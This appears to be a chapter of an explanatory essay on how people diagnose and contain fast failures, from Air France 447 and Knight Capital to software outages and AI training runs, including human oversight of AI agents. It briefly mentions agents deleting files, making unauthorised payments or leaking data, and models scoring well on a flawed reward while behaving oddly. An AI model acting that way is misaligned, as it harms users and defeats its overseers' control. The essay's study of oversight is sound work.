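The same researchers tested the 7-second budget on 57 people in a simulator in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025). Each participant took over nine times at 100 km/h, with a crash blocking the lane about 190 metres ahead. They did best when they had 5 to 6 seconds left after resuming control. Adding the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds gives a total of roughly 8 or 9 seconds. Participants who had been doing a memory task came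 closer to hitting the crashed vehicles and felt more at risk, but they did not ask for significantly more time. Drivers may therefore misjudge how much time they need.

The drivers in these experiments had little time, but they knew how to drive and could see the crash, so they could identify the problem almost at a glance. If the steering began to respond strangely for no obvious reason, a few seconds would not be enough to work out the cause, and the driver could only try to stop the car safely.

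### Minutes: Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The captain was resting and two co-pilots were in the cockpit when the autopilot disconnected because the airspeed readings disagreed. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed.

| Time since the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
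|---|---|
| 0 seconds | One co-pilot took the controls and soon began to pull the nose up |
| 11 seconds | The other said that they had lost the speeds |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning began to sound continuously |
| About 1 minute | The aircraft reached its highest point, and the displayed airspeeds agreed again |
| About 1½ minutes | The captain returned, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
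| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The flight recordings ended |

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Pilots recover by lowering the nose, but neither co-pilot mentioned the stall warning or identified the stall.

The crew detected the trouble almost at once, but they did not understand what was happening. The screen listed several consequences of the blocked probes but did not show that the airspeed readings were unreliable. An altitude alarm also sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. One co-pilot read out the messages while the other struggled to keep the wings level and let the aircraft climb steeply.

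The crew could have stabilised the aircraft without a full diagnosis. Its flight controls would have kept it nearly level with little or no movement of the nose, and the pilot needed to make only moderate corrections to keep the wings level. No airspeed display was wrong for more than about a minute. If the crew had held the nose and engine power steady, they would probably have had good readings again before they needed to know why the readings had failed.

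The airline had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, but neither co-pilot called for it. Both had practised it in a simulator within the previous six months, but without the many messages they faced on this flight. Neither had been trained to carry it out, or to fly by hand, at high altitude. The airline and the manufacturer already knew that ice had blocked airspeed probes on other flights. Those crews had not applied the emergency actions either, which had already shown that crews did not connect the procedure with what they saw.

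The stall warning later became misleading. When the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the data and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose, the right correction, made the data valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice, the pilot seems to have responded by pulling the nose back up. The captain could not easily work this out, because he had missed the first minute and a half and had no time to ask what had happened.

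The crew lacked the knowledge they needed even before they ran out of time. In forty-six seconds, two startled pilots could have held the aircraft steady, but they could not have worked out what a dozen conflicting signs meant. The French investigators concluded that a better understanding of high-altitude flight could have considerably helped them. In the thin air near the aircraft's ceiling, a steep climb quickly uses up speed that the engines cannot replace. A pilot who remembered this might have seen that descending was urgent, even without knowing about the ice.

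### Under an hour: Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker whose software sent customers' orders to the stock exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how this software lost the firm more than $460 million in 2012.

Knight had written new code for a trading programme due to begin on 1 August. A technician copied it to seven of the eight servers but missed the last, which still held code that the firm had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old code, so when orders with that setting reached the eighth server, the old code started to run. The old code had once counted the shares already traded and stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counting elsewhere without retesting the old code. The server therefore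 kept sending orders.

In 45 minutes, the system turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute.

The first usable sign came at 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened, when an internal system at Knight began sending emails that named the router and reported an error in the old code. It sent 97 before trading began. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building in one account, but they could not quickly tell where the position came from because the account collected trades from several sources.

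Engineers then tried to diagnose the fault while the system was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers still had the old code, and new trading orders now activated it there too, which made the problem worse. The SEC order does not explain the engineers' reasoning, but undoing the latest change is sensible when trouble starts on the day of a release. Here it failed because the fault was in the old code, on a server that the change had never reached. To see that, the engineers needed to know that the servers differed and that the reused setting had two meanings.

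Knight's staff didn't know enough to diagnose the fault, but they had enough time to stabilise the system. They could have stopped the losses by disconnecting the router, without understanding the old code. The SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance on when staff should disconnect a faulty system from the market. That decision is hard to make without guidance, because a broker that stops trading lets its customers down, and the fault may turn out to be trivial.

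A computer could have made that decision much faster. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. By the end, the firm held unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion in total. If these grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second. At that rate, even a connected limit of $200 million would have stopped the router in under a minute and a half.

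### Bainbridge's rule for fast failures

Bainbridge had proposed a way to decide in advance who should respond to a failure. It depends on how fast the failure develops and on what stopping the system would cost:

- If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down.
- If the process can safely be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, the operator can shut it down by hand.
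- If harm will follow within seconds and without warning, designers must provide a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs.
- If a failure is slower but the system has to keep running, operators may be able to buy time with responses they have practised until they no longer need to think about them.
- If a very fast failure would be unacceptable and designers cannot automate the response, nobody should build the system.

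Knight's router needed an automatic shutdown, but Air France 447 could not shut down in flight. When its autopilot disconnected, two pilots had to take over with only seconds to prepare. Bainbridge's rule suggests a practised response in this situation, and the investigators also wanted pilots to begin the unreliable-airspeed procedure automatically, before they fully understood the problem.

According to Bainbridge, practised responses require frequent practice on a realistic simulator, and enough understanding of how the system fails to be sure that the responses cover every category of failure. That isn't possible for unforeseen failures. The investigators noted that lost airspeed alone can produce more combinations of symptoms than any training programme could include. A response works best against unforeseen failures when it restores a safe state whatever the cause, as holding an aircraft's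 nose and power steady often does.

Nuclear designers apply a similar principle to the accidents they plan for. By convention in Germany and several other countries, the safety analysis cannot rely on anything operators do in the first 30 minutes, so the automatic systems must keep the reactor safe on their own for that long. Some standards use shorter periods. Operators therefore do not have to act early, but the convention does not stop them from overriding the automatic systems, as the crew at Three Mile Island did.

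Automatic protection can also fail, or shut down a healthy system. Even if each needless shutdown does little harm, the harm may add up when they happen every day, and people then tend to raise the limit that triggers the protection or disable it altogether. So designers still have to know roughly what normal operation looks like, even if they cannot list every fault.

### What AI developers can undo

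A training run is well suited to an automatic stop, because researchers can often pause it and later resume from a checkpoint. Suppose a run uses 10,000 processors that cost $2 an hour each. Pausing for six hours while researchers diagnose a problem costs $120,000 in idle machines. Training for three days on faulty data and discarding the result costs $1.44 million. In this example, stopping at every alarm is cheaper on average if more than one alarm in 12 is real.

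Restoring the run requires a checkpoint from before the fault began. If researchers keep only two days of checkpoints and notice the fault after three days, every saved copy contains the damage. They therefore have until the software deletes the last good copy to restore the run, and keeping a few older copies is an easy way to extend that time. Researchers also have to work out when the fault began, which may require part of the diagnosis. A checkpoint restores only the training system, so if the model can act on outside systems during training, going back to an earlier checkpoint won't undo what it did there.

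AI agents in use pose this problem more directly. Mitchell and colleagues list agents' potential harms, including deleting files, making unauthorised payments and publishing private data. Some of these are easier to reverse than others. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup and may be able to recover a payment, but it cannot undo the disclosure of a private document once strangers have read it. The time available to prevent that disclosure ends when the agent publishes the document, so a supervisor who watches for bad results will always be too late.

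One remedy is to require a person to approve an action before the agent takes it. The agent can then wait as long as the supervisor needs, but people who receive too many requests stop reading them. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions an hour and a careful review takes one minute. Reviewing every action would take 200 minutes per hour. If only ten are irreversible and the agent pauses only for those, review takes ten minutes. This depends on classifying actions correctly, and a series of harmless steps can add up to an irreversible change.

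Designers can also give people more time to intervene by making more actions reversible. For example, they can keep deleted files for a month, hold payments for a day, or have an agent work on a copy of a database before it changes the real one.

Stopping a model that people depend on can itself cause harm. If a hospital uses it to sort urgent messages, turning it off leaves a backlog that the hospital may no longer have enough staff to clear. The provider may be able to switch to an earlier version, but that will not help if the fault is in the serving software both versions use. Before any failure, someone therefore has to prepare a safe way to keep the service running. AI tools may help people diagnose the fault faster, but they cannot take back what an agent has already sent.

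### The dispute over human fallback

Laws often require a person to be ready to intervene. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act as requiring that overseers be able to watch for anomalies, avoid relying too much on the system, interpret its outputs, and intervene or override it. Article 14 also calls for a stop button or a similar way to stop the system safely.

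There is a good case for such duties. Agents choose their own sequences of actions, so developers cannot test every sequence beforehand, and somebody may have to judge an action at the time. People can also use a stop button without diagnosing the fault. One would have saved Knight Capital most of its money if the staff had known when to use it.

Critics reply that a person can be present without being able to do the job. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people near an automated system tend to take the blame for failures they had little control over. She compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. Her cases include Three Mile Island and Air France 447.

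Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that people cannot perform the oversight required of them. The policies can make matters worse, because the promise of oversight makes a faulty algorithm seem acceptable. Green recommends that, before adopting an algorithm, agencies justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

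Article 14 partly addresses these criticisms because it puts duties on the developer as well as the overseer. A developer who supplies a warning that nobody could act on in time has not made oversight effective. But Mitchell and colleagues object that governance frameworks in general list what overseers must be able to do and barely address whether people can realistically do it at each decision. A supervisor with a stop button and a training certificate could meet those frameworks' requirements on paper even with only three seconds to act.

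The person nearest the failure does not always take the blame. After Knight's losses, the SEC (2013) charged the firm, which paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC criticised the firm's missing controls, missing guidance and poor reviews, and did not treat the engineers' failed repair as the main problem.

The dispute is partly about what counts as evidence. A company that relies on people to stop an AI agent could measure how long its slower supervisors take to notice a fault and halt the agent, and how much irreversible harm the agent can do in that time. If that harm can happen before they halt the agent, a legal duty to intervene will not prevent it, and the company needs an automatic limit or a less powerful agent.

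## How engineers diagnose unexpected software outages

An automatic limit can stop a faulty system, but people still have to find the fault. In a large online service, no single person understands the whole system well enough to be sure of finding it. Different teams write different parts, other companies supply some of them, and engineers may change the software many times a day. When something unexpected happens, several people usually work together to notice, explain and contain it. Researchers call this work anomaly response. These outages are a hard test of premise 2, that people need a system model to reason about a novel failure, because everyone's model is incomplete.

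### What engineers can see

The STELLA report (2017) describes this work in detail. It comes from SNAFUcatchers, a consortium of the online marketplace Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University. About 20 people met for two days in March 2017. A team from each of the three companies described a failure it had dealt with and took questions from the other participants.

Engineers cannot observe a running program directly, the way a plant operator can walk out to a pump and listen to it. They type commands and infer from the results what the software is doing. The tools that produce those results are also software and can fail along with the system. In one of the workshop's cases, a faulty update stopped web servers from starting and also disabled the engineers' monitoring tools, which depended on the same web server program.

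Engineers therefore rely heavily on their models of the system, and no two people's models are quite the same. Each model also goes out of date as colleagues change the software. David Woods, the Ohio State professor who supervised the report, concludes that as a system becomes more complex, the accuracy of any one person's model of it falls rapidly. The group calls this Woods' theorem.

This generalisation comes from experience and has no mathematical proof, but a simple count makes it plausible. Ten parts form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs that might affect each other, and 100 parts form 4,950. An engineer who understands 45 pairs understands all of those in the small system but less than 1% of those in the large one. The count exaggerates the problem, because designers try to keep most parts from affecting each other. But an engineer's knowledge also goes out of date. If 2% of the connections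 change every week, an engineer who learns nothing new for a year will still be right about roughly 35% of them (0.98⁵²).

### The Logstash case

At one company, a normally reliable system that ran on several servers was starting extremely slowly, and even listing files on the main server took minutes. The engineers examined that server, the other servers and the internal network, and found nothing unusual. They then rearranged the network so they could start the system from a backup server. This switch makes sense if they believed the trouble was in the main server or its connections, though SNAFUcatchers describe what the engineers did more fully than what they thought.

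At first the backup seemed to work well, which supported that belief, but then it slowed down too. Two servers were unlikely to develop the same strange fault by chance, so the cause was probably outside both of them. The team began preparing for a major outage and kept looking for the cause.

The trouble came from Logstash, a program that collects the log messages in which other software records what it is doing. Logstash was behaving erratically and accepting messages from the main server only occasionally. This had a chain of effects:

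1. Messages waiting for Logstash filled the main server's network buffer, a temporary store for outgoing data.
2. The main server's own logging program could no longer send messages freely, and it began to stall.
3. The server also ran Snoopy, a program that records every command an engineer types, for audits and later reviews. Snoopy intercepted each command and tried to write it to the stalled log.
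4. The command hung until Snoopy gave up.

A buffer can also explain why the backup worked well at first, if the backup sent its messages to the same place. Suppose a server produces 100 messages a second and Logstash accepts 80. A buffer with room for 6,000 messages takes five minutes to fill, and until then nobody notices a delay.

When the engineers stopped Logstash, the main server finished starting up. A delay in Logstash had held up the server, which was sending it log messages, so logging could halt the system as well as monitor it. The engineers did not consider a cause further along the path of the messages until late in the incident. Their investigation made the delay worse because every command they typed produced another log message.

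Unlike the students with the phaser diagram, the engineers had to discover that their model of the system was missing a connection. They still needed a model to do this, because someone who does not know what a buffer is for cannot tell what a full one means. But they could start with a poor model and improve it during the failure. One workshop participant said of the group's expertise, "our skill is in being able to update our model efficiently and appropriately."

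### Situational and fundamental surprises

After an unexpected outage, engineers often say they didn't know the system worked that way. SNAFUcatchers distinguish two kinds of surprise, drawing on earlier safety research. A situational surprise fits what people already believe about the system, such as a disk filling up sooner than expected. People could have anticipated it, a better-tuned alarm could have prevented it, and they quickly learn what they need to from it. A fundamental surprise contradicts a basic belief about the system. Nobody would have set an alarm for it, and people must reconsider whatever else they based on that belief.

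The same fault can be either kind of surprise, depending on what the engineer already knows or believes. To an engineer who had seen a full buffer stall a server before, the Logstash fault would have been an unlucky combination of familiar problems. An engineer who believed that logging could only observe a system would have to ask which other monitoring tools could stop it. SNAFUcatchers describe fundamental surprises, which force engineers to give up a basic belief, as the rarer kind but still frequent in information technology. They did not count either kind, so it is unclear how often fundamental surprises occur.

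The workshop's participants used the term "dark debt" for weaknesses that arise from interactions between distant parts of a system and that nobody can recognise until they cause trouble. They gave Knight Capital's 2012 losses as an example. SNAFUcatchers argue that careful design, reviews and testing do not always prevent such failures, because companies had already used these methods on the systems that failed. That argument is weak in Knight's case, because the SEC found the firm's reviews and controls inadequate. Nobody at Knight foresaw the failure, but more careful checking might have revealed the weakness.

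### An hour at Etsy

For a master's thesis, Allspaw (2015), in *Trade-Offs Under Pressure*, reconstructed how engineers reasoned during a single outage at Etsy, where Allspaw has been chief technology officer. It took place on 4 December 2014, in the busy shopping season, and involved five infrastructure engineers and three product engineers. Allspaw combined their chat messages with records of the graphs they opened, the alerts they received and the code they changed. He also interviewed them, using prompts to help them recall what they had been thinking. *Trade-offs under pressure* (2020), a blog summary of the thesis, gives the sequence:

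| Time | What the engineers learned or did |
|---|---|
| 1:06 p.m. | Reports arrived that the homepage was showing generic popular items instead of personal recommendations |
| 1:18 | They noticed that requests for the contents of the homepage's sidebar had become very slow |
| 1:24 | They discussed whether the cause was a shop featured in the sidebar |
| 1:32 | They traced the errors to requests for one shop, which had closed |
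| 1:36 | They found a link to this shop in an article on Etsy's blog, and began to suspect the sidebar's blog section instead |
| About 1:40 | They brought in an engineer from the blog's team and decided to withdraw the article |
| 2:00–2:15 | They switched the sidebar back on without its blog section |

The engineers had correctly suspected a shop but were wrong about how it reached the sidebar. Etsy's software normally kept a copy of each shop's data to avoid fetching it again. It did not keep copies of error messages, so it tried to fetch the closed shop's data every time someone loaded the page.

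The team discussed five explanations. Allspaw identified three rules of thumb the team used to find the cause. They first looked for a recent software change that matched the trouble. When they found none, they considered anything else that might contribute. Among the possible explanations, they favoured those that came most easily to mind because the symptoms resembled a recent failure or an old one that had been hard to diagnose. When they changed the software, they relied more on colleagues than on automated tests to check the change, and twice they went ahead before the tests had finished.

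These rules save time, but they can mislead. When Knight Capital's engineers removed their latest change, they made the failure worse. Applying the rules also took considerable knowledge of the system. To judge whether a closed shop could slow down the homepage, for example, an engineer had to know where the sidebar got its data and what happened when a request failed.

### How explanations change

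Grayson (2019), in *Approaching Overload*, examined how teams adopt and abandon explanations in four incidents from companies connected with the SNAFUcatchers consortium. Grayson went through the chat logs, marked unexpected events, proposed explanations, changes to people's models and attempted repairs, and charted these over time. A later article, *Cognitive work of hypothesis exploration during anomaly response* (2020), discusses two of the four incidents.

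The responders usually considered several explanations at once and revised the list as evidence arrived. Sometimes they had to abandon an explanation they thought they had confirmed. In every incident, they filled gaps in their mental models as they worked, and problems appeared far from their source in the network. Because chat logs contain only what people typed, Grayson could not see explanations that engineers considered and silently dismissed.

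In *Demystifying the Fight Against Complexity*, Sruthi, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied a much larger sample of 93 developers' accounts of failures in 15 widely used open-source systems. They divided the accounts into 1,740 steps. When developers considered several explanations, they mostly either listed every immediate cause consistent with their model of the system or questioned that model.

In one account, a program crashed because an item it took from a list was empty. The developer assumed that several parts of the program could safely use the list at the same time, and checked every place in the code that added items to it. None of them could have added an empty item. That left the assumption about the list, which turned out to be wrong. Ruling out the other possibilities is an orderly way to find an error in a mental model, but it works only if the person has listed them all.

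### Restoring service before finding the cause

Lorin Hochstein, a reliability engineer who writes the blog Surfing Complexity, argued in June 2026 that responding to an outage is different from debugging. Someone debugging a program wants to find the fault and repair it permanently, while engineers responding to an outage try to stabilise the system first and will act on much weaker evidence. For example, they may undo a recent change only because the trouble began soon after it.

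Sruthi and colleagues' findings support this description. In 51.5% of the changes developers made to running systems, they were clearly unsure of their explanation for the problem, and they often used the change to test it. Acting early can save a lot of time. In 20 public reports of outages at Google's cloud service, debugging took 169 minutes on average, compared with about 37 for recovery.

Only 2.6% of the changes had documented harmful effects, but developers may be less willing to publish accounts of repairs that went badly. In one case, a developer thought a server was slow because it kept locking and unlocking its data, so they removed the lock. The server was actually slow because it was repeatedly searching the whole cluster for a scarce type of storage. Without the lock to slow it down, the search used up all the server's processing power.

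In April 2026, engineers at the social network Bluesky ended an outage two days before they found its cause, using a stopgap that made software choose local network addresses at random. Calabro (2026), in *April 2026 Outage Post-Mortem*, describes receiving an alert on Saturday 4 April and first suspecting the network, but its monitoring looked normal. Calabro then noticed a burst of log errors containing "address already in use" at the same times as the drops in traffic. The errors occurred because the server was running out of ports, the numbered endpoints that programs use for connections. Surfing Complexity's *Thoughts on the Bluesky public incident write-up* points out that the same message can also mean that two programs are trying to receive connections on one port. Someone who knew only this more familiar meaning would have searched in the wrong place.

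Calabro still did not know what was using up the ports. The errors affected stored copies of posts, user details and other data, so they did not indicate a single cause. On Monday the problem became much worse. The software logged every failed connection and was soon trying to write millions of messages a second, which slowed it and made it run out of memory and crash. When it restarted, its old connections still occupied the ports. About half of Bluesky's users had intermittent trouble for around eight hours, until the engineers put the stopgap in place.

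The engineers found the cause on Wednesday. A new internal service, launched the week before the outage, sent fewer than three requests a second, but some were for 15,000 to 20,000 posts at once, while a typical request was for 50 at most. Every other function on the server limited how many lookups it ran at the same time, but the programmers had left that limit out of the one that handled these requests.

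A few requests could do so much damage because they could use up the computer's ports for outgoing connections. A typical Linux computer has 28,232 of these ports and keeps each one reserved for about a minute after its connection closes. Bluesky's software kept up to 1,000 connections open for reuse, so a request for 15,000 posts could reuse those and open 14,000 more. A second such request within a minute would need another 14,000, bringing the total to 29,000, which is more ports than the computer has.

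Calabro had missed the new service, although it was a recent change. The engineers' measurements did not show which program was sending each request, and the engineers had assumed that requests would be small. Calabro also saw signs of lost network traffic and told users that another company was responsible, but the lost traffic turned out not to be the cause. Some errors occur even when a large system is healthy, so an engineer who looks hard enough during an outage can usually find one unrelated to the outage.

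To think of the stopgap, the engineers had to know that each local address has its own set of ports, but to make the repair, they had to know what the new service was requesting and how the server handled it. Calabro's account gives little detail about how they finally connected the request to the server's behavior, so it is better evidence about the failure than about their reasoning.

### What a team can know together

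Software companies divide a service into parts so that each team has less to understand. Surfing Complexity notes that this helps in ordinary work, but that outages often involve several parts. Engineers then have to combine their knowledge.

Engineers diagnosing an outage can benefit from having different mental models of the system. Suppose each of five engineers knows 30% of the connections that might matter in a failure. If their knowledge is independent, the probability that at least one of them knows a given connection is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If they all learned the system from the same outdated diagram, that probability will be close to 30%, and they may all be wrong about the same things.

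Combining that knowledge uses up some of the remaining time budget. SNAFUcatchers describe how a newcomer has to learn what was happening before the trouble, how it first appeared, what others have tried and what resulted. The people who can explain this best are busy with the diagnosis. If each briefing takes five minutes, briefing eight people separately takes 40 minutes of a colleague's time. Someone must also keep track of everyone's tasks, because a new development can make a task pointless or dangerous. Putting one person in charge reduces the number of conversations, but everybody may then have to wait for that person.

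Experienced teams can reduce the effort that coordination takes. In the workshop's cases, colleagues who were not needed stayed out of the chat, and managers left the responders alone. People who had worked together before could use very short messages because they knew what the others understood. Some organisations keep their experts in regular contact with the system, so they have less to catch up on when they join a response. In a larger study, *The Secret Lives of SREs*, Maguire examined 62 incident responses at four organisations and reports that incident management works very differently from existing models of it.

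People with different models may also disagree about what is wrong. Surfing Complexity's *Treating uncertainty as a first-class concern* (2023) discusses Watts-Englert and Woods's comparison of two space shuttle missions. In the successful mission, engineers used a process called cooperative advocacy to bring together different perspectives and deal with uncertainty. The process was not used in the other mission, which ended in tragedy. The comparison suggests that the process may help, but the two missions may have differed in many other ways that affected the outcome.

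Case studies are better at showing how people find a fault than how often they fail to find one. The three companies in the STELLA workshop chose their own cases, and in each case the engineers blocked or limited the damage. Engineers who already know the cause may also remember their search as more orderly than it was. These studies did not measure how much difference a team's knowledge makes, which would require giving similar teams different knowledge and the same unfamiliar failure.

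The cases show that a team can sometimes find a fault that none of its members understood at the start. For this to work, somebody has to know each important part of the system or be able to investigate it quickly, and the others need to know enough about that part to realise when it matters. At Etsy, the engineers had to discover that the blog was involved before they could think of calling someone from the blog's team. Team members also need to share their reasons for believing an explanation, so that a colleague can notice when new evidence contradicts it.

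Surfing Complexity's *Synthesis is harder than analysis* argues that responders have to understand how the parts of a system normally fit together to make sense of what is going wrong. Having a specialist in each part may not be enough. At Bluesky, an expert on the new service could have found its large requests reasonable, while an expert on the server could have seen only that it was short of ports. Someone had to know, or work out, that a single request could open thousands of connections.

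A team can therefore reduce how much each person has to know, but its members still have to keep their knowledge up to date. If nobody has worked on a part of the system for years, adding more people to the chat will not restore the knowledge they have all forgotten.

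## How people diagnose new failures in model training and serving

Like the engineers at Etsy and Bluesky, people who train and serve AI models have to act before they know what has gone wrong, and to combine what several teams know. Unlike those engineers, they also have to deal with cases where every machine and program works as intended but the model learns something nobody wanted. They therefore have to decide whether to look for the fault in the software or in what the model learned.

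Public records describe six main kinds of failure, and several of them look alike at first.

| Failure | First visible sign | Competing explanations | A test that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware stops | The run halts | A dead processor, a broken network link, a software bug | Check each machine and restart without the suspects |
| Hardware silently computes wrongly | Often none, sometimes an odd loss | A faulty chip, numerical instability, bad data | Repeat the same step on other machines |
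| Numerical instability | The loss jumps, or values inside the model keep growing | Bad data, adjustments that are too large, rounding errors, the model's design | Train on the same data from another checkpoint, or change one setting at a time |
| Data fault | The loss shifts, or the model produces strange text | An unstable model, a bug in loading the data | Test the model on separate text and search the training data |
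| Flawed reward | Users or testers notice odd behaviour while the scores look good | The reward, the example answers, the model's instructions | Compare the rewards for answers with and without the behaviour |
| Serving fault | Users complain of worse answers | A changed model, a group of faulty servers, chance | Send the same prompts to the same model on different servers |

### Hardware that stops or miscalculates

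The processors in a training run must stay synchronized, so one broken machine can stop them all. If each processor fails once in five years on average, a run on 10,000 of them will lose one about every four hours.

*OPT* (2022) reports that hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts in two months while Meta trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 992 processors. Each time, engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the ones that failed and resumed from the last checkpoint. They took more than 100 machines out of use, from which they estimated that there were also at least 70 automatic restarts. Meta published the engineers' logbook, which other developers have rarely done. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) says that hardware faults mostly appeared as timeouts, in which one processor stops waiting for another to reply. A timeout shows that a reply didn't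 arrive, but not which machine failed or why.

Developers have since automated most of this work. Meta reported in 2024 that training its Llama 3 models was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about eight times a day, and that only three interruptions needed significant manual work. Engineers can leave these failures to a preset procedure because restarting the job on healthy machines works no matter what broke.

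Six of the Llama 3 interruptions came from silent data corruption, in which a processor returns a wrong result without reporting an error. That count includes only detected cases. Engineers can look for this corruption by repeating a calculation on another machine, but a mismatch is conclusive only if healthy machines always give identical results. In large runs they may not, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding. *EnergyCal* (2026) replayed parts of a run to study its failures, but did not certify that the replays matched to the last bit.

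### Loss spikes

Google had about 20 loss spikes, or sudden jumps in the training loss, while training PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model it described in 2022. *COPUS* (2026) recounts that the team went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the data that had set it off.

The PaLM team tested whether the skipped data was bad by training on it from a different checkpoint, and the loss spikes did not return. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) cites this as a sign that problematic text alone cannot explain the spikes. They seem to require a certain combination of data and parameters, which skipping the data avoids. This fix worked even though nobody could fully explain the spikes.

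Sometimes the data is the cause. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early spikes to passages that consisted of a single repeated token. The team's software had sorted passages by a code calculated from the text, which put identical passages next to each other. According to the report, the spikes did no measurable harm, so the team left the passages in.

Newer training runs recover from high losses automatically. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, the largest with 375 billion parameters. Every half hour, a program checked the largest model's recent losses. If ten losses in a row were above 0.97 and at least one was above 1.2, it restarted the run from the last checkpoint before the high losses began.

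Late in the first phase of training, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, and the run resumed from step 199,500. Five of the next six attempts spiked at step 199,538. Engineers then restarted from step 196,000, and the run passed step 199,538 without trouble. The spikes returned about a thousand steps later, and the run resumed from the same checkpoint more than 40 times before a rollback to an earlier checkpoint got it past them.

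If the replays used the same data, these failures resemble PaLM's, in that the data did no harm to a model that reached it from an earlier checkpoint. The team deliberately set no limit on restarts, because repeated failures at one step are a sign to an engineer that the checkpoint itself may be the problem. The engineer then has to judge how far to go back, but can do so without knowing what caused the spikes. The deepest rollback undid 4,217 steps, or about 141 billion tokens, which is less than 1% of the whole run.

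An early warning of a spike would make rollbacks less wasteful, but the team found little sign of one. The size of the gradient, the adjustment computed from the latest data, was informative only in the last ten steps before a spike. The team suspects that spikes continued late into training because the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, stayed at its peak. In the one model whose learning rate gradually fell, 91% of the spikes came in the first 40% of training, compared with 43% to 67% for the other runs. But that model was also the smallest and trained on much less text, so the falling learning rate may not explain the difference.

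Other researchers have looked for the cause in rounding errors. Training software often stores numbers in a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits, and *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* describes evidence that these errors can build up until a run fails after long training. *EnergyCal* tested whether a few unusually large changes to certain parts of a model trigger a spike. The researchers replayed two spikes, altering a single update in each of 14 attempts. None of the changes rescued the run, even when the researchers completely froze the suspected parts for that step. Either they suspected the wrong parts, or the problem had begun before the update they changed.

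### How Marin found a weakness in its model's design

In 2025, Marin, an open project that trains language models in public, was training a model with 32 billion parameters. The loss spiked often but recovered quickly, and outside experts disagreed about whether this mattered. Marin noted in its public log that unusually large updates to the parameters always came before a spike. The team therefore limited the size of the gradients, then of the updates, and finally skipped any step with an abnormally large update. These standard fixes may have softened the spikes but did not stop them, so the team needed a better explanation. The large updates were probably an early symptom of the fault rather than its cause.

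By step 80,000 the team could no longer avoid the spikes. It then changed one part of the run at a time, according to Marin's retrospective. The team first rebuilt the history of recent steps kept by the optimizer, the software that turns gradients into updates, in case that history was the problem. The run was stable for a few thousand steps before the spikes came back. The team then tried a different optimizer, Muon, which prevented the spikes for only a little longer. That left the model's parameters and design as the likely source.

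The team suspected attention, the part of the model that determines how much each earlier token affects the next prediction. The model computes a list of numbers called a query for the current token and a list called a key for each earlier token. It multiplies the matching numbers in the query and each key, adds the products to get a score, and converts the scores into shares of attention. A token that scores 1 higher than another gets 73% of the attention the two share, and a token that scores 10 higher gets more than 99.99%. Large numbers in the queries and keys can therefore make the model attend almost entirely to one token, and a modest change in the parameters may then switch its attention abruptly to another.

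QK-Norm prevents this by rescaling queries and keys to a standard size before the model compares them. Marin switched to a design with QK-Norm and kept the parameters it had already trained. The loss rose at first, recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and never spiked that way again. The team had known of QK-Norm from the start but left it out because an earlier 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter trial had both been stable without it.

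This is good evidence that attention was involved, but it does not show that QK-Norm was the only possible fix. When the team made the switch, it also lowered the learning rate and raised it again. Marin notes that Meta seems to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without QK-Norm, so better settings might also have worked.

A run can deteriorate without a spike. *No Second Run* (2026) describes a model whose layers are divided into parts called experts, with a router that sends each token to a few of them. During a trial run, the average measure of how evenly the experts shared the work looked normal, but two of the 48 layers were badly unbalanced. The team traced this to a change in the load-balancing code and how that change interacted with the optimizer. Changing several settings together greatly reduced the imbalance at the same point in the main run, but the team could not tell which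 change had helped. One of the two layers later became unbalanced again.

### When an explanation becomes a recipe

The developers of Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also had to control growing attention scores. They used a form of the Muon optimizer. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) describes a pattern other researchers had seen under Muon, in which the highest scores climb steadily until attention becomes too concentrated and the gradients spike. The Kimi team's remedy, QK-Clip, checks the highest score in each attention head, one of several units that compute attention in parallel. If the score is above 100, QK-Clip shrinks the parameters that produce the queries and keys. If the highest score is 150, for example, multiplying both the queries and the keys by √(100/150), or about 0.82, brings it back to 100.

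QK-Clip soon became a routine remedy. *Motif 3* (2026) applied it every ten steps, with a limit on attention scores of 100 for most of training and 200 for very long texts. An engineer using it can control the scores without working out why they grow.

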